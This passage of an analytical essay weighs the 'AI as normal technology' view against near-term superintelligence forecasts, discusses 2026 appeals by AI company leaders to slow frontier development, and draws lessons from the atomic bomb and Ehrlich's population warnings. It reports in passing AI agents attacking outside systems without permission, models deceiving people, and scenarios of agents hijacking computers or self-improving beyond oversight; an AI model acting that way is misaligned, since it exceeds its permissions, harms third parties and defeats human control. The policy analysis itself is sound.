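Even if coding took no time, the overall speedup would be only a factor of 1/0.64, or about 1.56. For a larger speedup, AI would also have to speed up the other work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. In this illustration, more coding activity counts as faster work, but some of that activity may have produced code that nobody needed.

OpenAI's revenue has risen much faster. Sherwood News reported that the annualised figure went from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Customers are unlikely to increase their spending this quickly on something they find useless, though revenue doesn't measure how much they benefit.

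AI has also mastered some benchmarks surprisingly quickly. In late 2025, the joint statement in Asterisk said that AI might match human experts on existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, reported a best score of about 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026 and 62.7% on the standard set-up in September. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 97.6% on a corrected set of problems, according to QbitAI.

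Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view is about how slowly capabilities affect society, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. They also think that the tasks easiest to score are often the least like professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but this was weak evidence of whether it could practise law. Distinguishing capabilities from their effects on society is reasonable, but it makes Narayanan and Kapoor's view hard to refute quickly. If the evidence against it has to come from earnings and productivity, that evidence may arrive too late for governments to use.

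Slow adoption so far isn't strong evidence for their view either. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. *AI 2027* also begins with unreliable agents and modest gains, so disappointing early figures are compatible with both views.

### What the two sides expect to see

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both teams looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In the joint statement, they agree that AI will be a normal technology until somebody develops "strong AGI". By this they mean AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and can do almost anything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, the world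 won't be normal.

They disagree about how likely that is. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no one can produce strong AGI just by improving models in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. They expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

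In 2025, both sides thought that AI in early 2029 would probably still be unable to discover new science independently, and might still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier, so the two sides probably now agree less about the next few years.

The table shows where their views lead to different expectations.

| What to watch | If AI is normal technology | If superintelligence is near |
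|---|---|---|
| AI research, once AI does most of the coding | Other steps hold it back and progress speeds up modestly | AI takes over those steps too, and progress speeds up dramatically |
| Companies that get much better models | They need years to reorganise before they gain much | The gap shrinks, because AI learns the work and adapts to it |
| Workers whose tasks AI takes over | They move to new tasks, including the oversight of AI | AI soon does the new tasks better as well |
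| Forecasts of elections | Trained teams with simple tools keep up with AI | AI may pull clearly ahead |

Research inside AI companies is the most informative case, because a company can use its own system without waiting for customers or regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would become superintelligent, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the system. But they admit that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, is therefore more relevant to the dispute than figures about ordinary firms. However, METR gave a wide range, and a doubling is far short of an intelligence explosion.

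According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan has also said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a better test than an exam because an assistant has to handle requests and websites that its developers never anticipated.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests watching whether laws, schools and labour markets adapt within years or break down within months, and whether harm grows faster than oversight. He expects governments to manage most uses of AI, but thinks there is a small risk of a complete break with the past. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people can easily combine the two views, because each has its own account of how technology affects society. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely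 to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. A government that finds them convincing therefore has good reason to keep some protection in case they are wrong.

### Who has to prove what

Better measurements may not end the dispute. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about AI's future are largely about how technology changes history, and that technical knowledge can't settle them. Their article predates Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but describes the same division between people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it will.

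Their best example is a long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Both accept that a single technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Kurzweil thinks each technology is replaced by one with a steeper curve, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis thinks progress as a whole will level off too. Before any such leveling off, the same data can fit both accounts.

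Confident extrapolations have both overestimated and underestimated technological change. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis predicted that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

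Fisher and Severini think that people who expect a transformation have more to prove, because they have to show that machines can be intelligent, that people could recognise this intelligence, that long-run historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain of all this. Expert surveys are weak support, because people who take the idea seriously are more likely to answer them. About 68% of the respondents in the surveys that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys.

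Kurzweil has a heavy burden of proof because he calls the singularity humanity's destiny. Chan and colleagues have less to prove, since they argue only that an intelligence explosion is plausible and dangerous enough to prepare for. Their mechanism needs research to accelerate for a few years and doesn't rely on a law of history. Narayanan and Kapoor also need to defend their assumption that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise, because none of those technologies could do research. Fisher and Severini are right that the transformation view needs more assumptions, but this doesn't make it safe to plan only for AI as a normal technology.

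They also warn that believing AGI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If companies and governments think somebody is bound to build it, each has a reason to get there first, and the race may produce AGI. Companies and governments have more room to choose if they recognise how uncertain the outcome is.

### Resilience instead of drastic action

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts to agree, so they favour policies that help whichever view is right. They call this approach resilience, which means taking steps before harm occurs so that a society can limit the damage from a shock and keep functioning. Governments can build early warning systems, pay for research on risks and protect whistleblowers. The *AI 2027* team supports similar measures. Both teams want independent audits, more technical expertise in government, and governments that watch for an intelligence explosion that a company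 keeps secret.

Resilience involves putting much of the defence where an attack would take effect. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a user who wants to sell shoes from one who wants to steal passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would make biological attacks harder whether or not the attackers used AI.

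Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic action would concentrate power. If a government allows only a few companies to build powerful AI, those companies face less competition, and a flaw in one model can affect every service that depends on it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that such restrictions would have to keep getting harsher. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could rely on controlling enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Governments might therefore end up deciding which research people may publish.

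In the later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary restrictions. They acknowledge that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who don't need to reorganise a company before they can do harm, but they argue that defenders have the same tools. For years, freely available programs have found security flaws at a scale no human could match, and these programs have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect a difficult transition, because many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

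Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that AI is a turning point, but they accept a version of the claim that passivity is a mistake. They say the US government has invested far too little in resilience, partly because it requires Congress and many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few companies without them. They warn that neglecting resilience now may force policymakers to take more burdensome and less effective measures later. Their position also leaves room for ordinary regulation. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

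Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour openly released models, which keep a few companies from controlling AI, though they admit that such models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But open release, unlike an audit requirement, would be hard to reverse, because a government can't recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

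Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is secret and it raises distinct problems. This is a serious gap, because a small group with obedient AI soldiers could seize power, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, while ordinary businesses are still working out how to make money from AI.

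## The appeals of 2026 from inside the AI companies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to have decades to notice and correct their mistakes with AI. In 2026, some heads of leading AI companies said publicly that the decisive period might be only a year or two away. Their appeals are a good test of the influence step, because a chief executive who thinks his industry is on a dangerous path can himself change some of what it does.

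### Amodei's warning in January

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the arrival of advanced AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He defines advanced AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million such geniuses appears in about 2027. It might be hostile, or it might obey terrorists or a dictator. Even a peaceful one could put huge numbers of people out of work or change the world faster than anyone could adapt. He thinks a competent security official would call such a country perhaps the most serious threat in a century.

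Amodei's public evidence is that AI systems have improved predictably for about a decade as developers gave them more computing power and training tasks. His other evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where some of the best engineers he has met now leave almost all their coding to AI. He thought the company might be one or two years from AI that builds its successor without help. He also acknowledged that progress might turn out much slower, and that many effects on society could come a few years after the technology.

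The passive people in this essay are the many US policymakers who, Amodei says, see nothing to worry about. But he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that its creation "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". If one company refused to build it, he said, others would build it almost as quickly, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would continue.

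His requests were modest compared with the danger he described. He wanted governments to start with limited rules and strengthen them if the evidence of danger grew, because drastic rules might provoke a backlash and the sceptics might be right. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from authoritarian states, which might give democracies a lead of a few years that they could use to build AI more carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for these remedies than for its warnings. Yet Amodei admitted that US policymakers had largely rejected even these proposals, and he blamed the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn.

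The claim that others would build it anyway is a weaker reason to continue than it looks. It implies that a single company would change little by stopping, but Amodei has since acknowledged that a leading company speeds up the whole field. If so, a leading company that stopped would slow the field, even if only by months. Believing the claim can also help make it true. Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, and Fisher and Severini say the same of the belief that AGI is inevitable.

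### From a warning to a slower pace

Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July. MacAskill and Moorhouse had argued that researchers should use their bargaining power before AI can do their jobs, and a joint letter is a mild use of that power. Amodei links to the letter where he names the plan he published in September.

By then Amodei had also complained that politics moves slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

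In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. AI agents had also attacked outside systems without permission in several incidents that year, most seriously at OpenAI but also at Anthropic. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears a more capable group of agents that behaves just as badly. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

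He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that time couldn't act independently or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

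This requires safety research to progress very fast. In the terms of Bostrom's model, two years of research would remove three-quarters of the risk if the risk halved every year, but less than a tenth if it fell by 5% a year. Like Amodei, Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers have dangerous systems to study.

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Some countries supervise banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
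2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

The plan contradicts his January essay less than it seems to, because in January he allowed for a "slight moderation" of the pace, and in September he said progress would still seem fast. But the obstacles he had listed in January, which were rivals, profits and authoritarian states, all remained. His two new reasons show that slowing down had become more urgent, but they make it more feasible only if they also persuade the people who were preventing it.

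They did persuade some of his competitors. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and that Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too. But Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a new model would protect the public from its misuse, but the company could still use it to help build the next one, which is the first danger on Amodei's list.

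### Wang and the "lazy" argument

Wang published *Superintelligence is arriving* two days after Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. His argument begins in December 2024, when AI models began to do extremely well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students (Raj, 2026). Wang reasoned that the exam's hardest problems demand more intellectual ability than most people's daily work. He concluded that AI couldn't yet do that work because it lacked specialised knowledge, context and practical skill, not intelligence. Two years of work on these produced systems that were good at coding, cybersecurity and tasks with many steps. He thinks the Riemann proof shows the same thing at a higher level, and that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" are what still separate AI from superhuman performance in every field.

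Specialists certified the proof on 21 November, the day before Wang's post, although Raj's article describes it as still under scrutiny. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Lean is a programming language for checking proofs, and Mathlib is its shared library of mathematics. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis exactly as Mathlib states it, and not some easier theorem. Two of the programs that checked the proof itself are mathematically guaranteed not to accept a false one.

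The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, also treats the proof as formally verified. The institute offers $1 million for a solution, but it is deliberately taking its time over the evaluation and expects that reaching a "rigorous human understanding" of the proof will be arduous. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard welcomed the result but was a little disappointed that AI had produced the proof, which he said nobody yet fully understands.

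The proof is therefore good evidence of capability, but it gives weaker support to Wang's conclusion about every other field. Know-how, plumbing and experimentation are much the same obstacles that lead Narayanan and Kapoor to expect decades of slow change. Wang can answer that they took only about two years to overcome in coding, but code and formal proofs are unusually easy to check. Volunteers certified 17 million lines in a day, while it takes years to find out whether a new drug is safe for long-term use.

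The proof better supports another of Wang's claims. According to TheWrap, he fears that research could accelerate beyond what people can "understand or monitor". Mathematicians could accept a proof they didn't understand because they had trustworthy checkers. No comparable checker can certify the goals of a new AI system, so people who let AI design its successor would have to accept something they didn't understand and couldn't verify.

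Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that Wang called it "lazy thinking" to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only remaining problem. He finds it hard to imagine people staying in control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. He thinks that even companies that solve the technical problems of safety would still have to decide not to hand society over to AI.

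Wang and Amodei agree on a good deal, although this sounds like a direct rejection of Amodei's January passage. Both expect AI to surpass people soon and think people can still affect what happens next. They differ over what companies are free to choose. In January, Amodei thought companies could choose how carefully to build powerful AI but not whether anyone built it. Wang thinks they can also choose how far to let AI improve itself and how much of society it should run. By November, Amodei had moved closer to this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

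Wang asks for much less. He wants companies to take "meaningfully different actions" from those on the default path, but the most specific one he mentions is in a follow-up post, where he says Mark Zuckerberg has called on every AI company, Meta included, to devote the vast majority of its computing power to serving people and customers instead of to self-improvement. Under such a rule, the computing power used for self-improvement could still grow. If a company cut self-improvement's share from half to a fifth while tripling its total computing power, the amount available for self-improvement would rise by 20%.

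### What governments and companies did next

President Trump refused to slow down. Alberto quotes him as replying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement with internal and external reviews of the technology. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord therefore supports something like the first step of Amodei's plan but does not include the second step's limits on pace.

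China was also hostile to the proposal. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook" and that the *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. The United States and China still agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline can help the two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't oblige either of them to slow AI development.

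Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Wang cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model as proof of the company's commitment to safety. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg had mentioned the same delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. A delayed launch, like Musk's suggestion, keeps a model from the public without necessarily slowing research.

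The executives' influence depended on what they were trying to change. Amodei could open his own company to inspectors within weeks, and a rival promised to follow. But he couldn't make his rivals slow down, and Anthropic would risk losing its lead if it slowed down alone.

Amodei has a theory of how one company can influence the others, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This can work for a practice that attracts staff and costs little to copy. It is less likely to work for slower development, which Amodei now wants most, because a company that slows down may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't.

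That may be why his November essay turns to legislation. Besides the speed limits, he wants laws that require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators and pace their progress. He still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. As with Karnofsky's advice to wait until "the time comes", nobody outside the company can tell what evidence would be enough.

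In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to compete on safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's safety practices are badly inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example without being in the lead. Amodei had already argued that a leader has more influence, although he conceded that leading also accelerates the field. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much safer and how much faster Anthropic makes the industry, and nobody has measured either effect.

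### Motives and arguments

The people who issue these warnings profit from the technology they call decisive. Quartz said the January essay read partly as a "positioning statement". Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one possible reading of the September essay, but chooses to take Amodei at his word. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft IPO prospectus and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

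Commercial interests can explain some of what the executives ask for. Amodei says a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An agreement to slow down favours whoever is ahead when it begins, and Alberto regards Anthropic and OpenAI as well ahead of everyone else. Meta, which is not one of the two leaders, would probably lose less than they would from a rule that moves computing power from self-improvement to customers. Each executive may be sincere and still find the remedy that suits his company more convincing.

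The warnings have not obviously hurt Anthropic financially either. Amodei noted in January that people had told him to stop contradicting the government on AI regulation, but that Anthropic's value had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. This weakens the argument that a chief executive who gives such warnings must be sincere because he is speaking against his own interests. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the accusation that Amodei is protecting his market position, and believes he feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming.

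Readers don't have to decide who is right about his character, because an argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to gain. Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq in the same week that Alpöge announced his proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge had asked Amodei whether he could announce it so close to the flotation. The timing was excellent publicity, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, which anyone can verify by running the checkers.

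Amodei's motives matter more because much of what he says about the pace of AI research comes from inside Anthropic, where outsiders can see little. METR's estimate of that pace supports him but covers a wide range. His proposal for embedded evaluators is therefore the most important one for anyone who distrusts him. It also looks the least like advertising, since evaluators with real access might report that the company had exaggerated its progress or hidden an accident. They would have to be free to publish their findings without the company's approval.

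### Urgency as a reason to race

Trump's reply to Amodei shows that someone can accept that AI is decisive and still draw the opposite lesson. If the winner gets everything, slowing down looks like the passive and dangerous course. Aschenbrenner reasoned similarly in 2024.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race can do harm even if no race is under way, because it makes governments less willing to cooperate and may start a race. Developers who believe they are in a race also have a reason to cut corners on safety.

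Amodei's appeals contain some of this rhetoric. In January, he wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could while still comfortably beating the autocracies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September he still favoured restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and stronger protection against model theft. So he was asking China to cooperate on the pace of AI development while trying to keep it behind, which makes Xi's reaction less surprising.

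The restrictions have a purpose in the plan, because the further behind China is, the more safely American companies can slow down. But a large American lead also gives China less reason to join a slowdown, which would preserve its disadvantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought rival powers could most easily agree to share the future while neither knew who would win. By that reasoning, export controls may give American companies time to be cautious while making an international agreement harder to reach. A great deal depends on how much time the companies gain and whether they use it to be careful or simply to extend their lead.

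### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harms

Another objection is that dramatic warnings distract societies from dealing with the harm AI already does. Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two co-authors made it in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*. They also considered extinction by a superintelligence unlikely.

In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more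 worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that each new worry pushes out an old one. But people in an experiment read a few headlines, whereas in 2026 the public heard such warnings for months, often from the heads of the AI companies. Parliaments and research funders also have to divide limited time and money among problems, while people answering a survey can easily worry about two things at once.

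The appeals draw attention to some present effects of AI and away from others. Amodei's January essay discusses unemployment, the concentration of wealth and the role of AI in some suicides, so he isn't concerned only with superintelligence. But he also tells readers that some popular complaints, such as the amount of water data centres use, aren't real problems, and that public anger needs a better target. He may be right about the water, but he is an executive openly trying to redirect concern away from a present effect of his own industry. The experiments can't show whether a legislature that spends a session on limiting the pace of AI research will still have time to pass a law on deepfakes.

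## Two earlier warnings: the atomic bomb and population growth

Nobody can yet say whether the executives who warned about AI in 2026 were right, but two older warnings are easier to judge. In 1939, physicists told the US government that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that population growth would soon cause mass famine. All of them insisted that there was no time to wait.

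### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A splitting atom can release particles that split other atoms, and a fast enough chain of these splits would make a bomb. He kept the idea secret for years. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. Their letter of 2 August 1939 was meant to warn the Americans that Germany might be working on such a bomb, according to Physics World.

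The letter's request was more modest than its fame suggests. According to the Nuclear Museum, the request was for support for a large experiment to find out whether a sustained chain reaction was possible. Roosevelt approved a serious programme only in October 1941, after the British pressed him. That programme grew into the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year.

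By then Germany was no longer competing to build a bomb. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, describes how the Nazi government decided against a large bomb project in June 1942. Its experts expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the workers and materials. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist on the programme, also couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war, so the Manhattan Project had no rival for most of its duration.

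Belfield thinks the scientists' mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. He argues that the cost of developing them would have been hard to justify in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union caught up within four years of the war only because its spies learned so much from the American project. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, governments might have found it easier to agree on controls. This is guesswork, and it may blame the physicists too much, because their letter achieved little for two years.

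A reader of Belfield's essay objected that the physicists made the right decision given what they knew, since a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was possible and would have been catastrophic. Belfield largely agrees. But even a reasonable fear is worth checking, and good intelligence about Germany in 1942, three years before the first test, would have removed the main reason to hurry.

### Why only one scientist left

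The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. The Independent quotes his later admission that his first reflex was "to put the whole thing out of my mind", like someone ignoring the first symptoms of a fatal disease. He changed his mind because he feared Germany would build one. Miller (2005) reproduces a 1985 passage in which Rotblat says he convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb solely to deter Hitler from using his.

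Rotblat joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat also saw that if the Americans needed so long to build a bomb, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. When he learned late that year that they had given up, he asked to leave.

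In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat says security officers then produced a thick dossier accusing him of being a spy. Their chief conceded it was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

Many of the others had also joined because of Germany. Rotblat found that the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would hurt their careers. Most, he says, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

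A commenter on Belfield's essay points out that other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information about Germany as Rotblat, so ignorance doesn't explain why they stayed. They had started the work because they feared Germany, but by late 1944 they had other reasons to continue. A company or government that speeds up AI development because of a rival could guard against continuing after that reason is gone by deciding in advance what evidence would make it slow down.

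### Efforts to restrain the bomb

In June 1945, a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race. In July, about 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking President Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. They warned that uncontrolled rivalry would leave cities everywhere in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". Belfield reports that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman. In August, the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

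The scientists were right about the arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Early proposals for international control failed, which Belfield attributes to American indifference and Stalin's distrust.

American experts then overestimated the Soviet Union as well. In 1957 an official study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap", and intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961 they found it had four, while the United States had about forty. Belfield thinks the false alarm brought the missile build-up forward by around five years.

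Scientists also helped limit nuclear weapons. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Rotblat had signed, as had Einstein shortly before he died. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Two years later, Rotblat and Russell helped start the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

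Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, a quarter of a century after Hiroshima. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have built nuclear weapons despite it. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their own nuclear arms in 1972. Belfield traces some of the ideas behind that agreement to a seminar at Harvard and MIT, many of whose members later worked in government.

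Since the Cold War, the two countries have dismantled most of their weapons. But Glaser's *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (2025) warned that the number of nuclear weapons worldwide was rising again, for the first time since the Cold War ended. The American Physical Society lecture abstract *The Growing Danger of Nuclear Weapons* adds that states are abandoning arms control agreements that took great effort to reach.

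Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this doesn't show that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be

0.99^80 ≈ 0.45

Sagan had good reason to date the time of perils from the arrival of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Even at a 2% annual risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be about 20%. The long peace is therefore weak evidence that arms control worked, since deterrence and luck could explain much of it.

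The physicists had more influence when they asked for the bomb than when they asked for restraint. Governments built it within four years of deciding to, but took 25 years to put a treaty against its spread in place.

### What Ehrlich predicted

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) opens with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The original edition set these famines in the 1970s, and the 1971 revision extended them into the 1980s. He expected at least ten million people to starve each year in the 1970s.

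Ehrlich had some evidence for his warnings. The world's population had taken about 80 years to double to two billion by 1930 and was now doubling every 35 years. Bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 had wiped out a decade of progress in food production in developing countries. A sympathetic obituary in Down To Earth, *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, calls his warnings overstated but at least plausible at the time.

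He also calculated that 900 more years of such growth would put about 100 people on every square yard of the Earth's surface, including the sea. Like Karnofsky's calculation about economic growth, this shows that the trend has to end, but not when or how. Ehrlich wrote that either birth rates would fall or death rates would rise, and he saw no sign that birth rates in poor countries were about to fall as they had in rich ones. The world population growth rate peaked in 1968, the year his book appeared, and then fell as people had fewer children.

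According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, famines killed about 130 million people in the hundred years before 1970 and fewer than nine million between 1970 and 2022. Ehrlich had expected more deaths than that in a single year.

This comparison is a little unfair to Ehrlich. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) says that the foundation's data cover only events that killed at least 100,000 people and leave out chronic hunger. Ehrlich included hungry people who died of disease, and he cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year. By that broad count, the ten million deaths a year he predicted would have been little or no increase.

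But Ehrlich also said that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, a prediction that doesn't depend on the definition of starvation. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) reports that the death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, while life expectancy rose from 57 to 73 years.

Farmers grew far more food than Ehrlich had expected, largely because of the new wheat and rice varieties of the Green Revolution. He had written that these could provide only a decade or two of extra time at best. Forty years after the book, he told Publishers Weekly that they had been "more successful than we expected". But Our World in Data cautions that people often overrate the role of food supply in the decline of famine deaths, and that better health and other long-term changes also contributed a lot.

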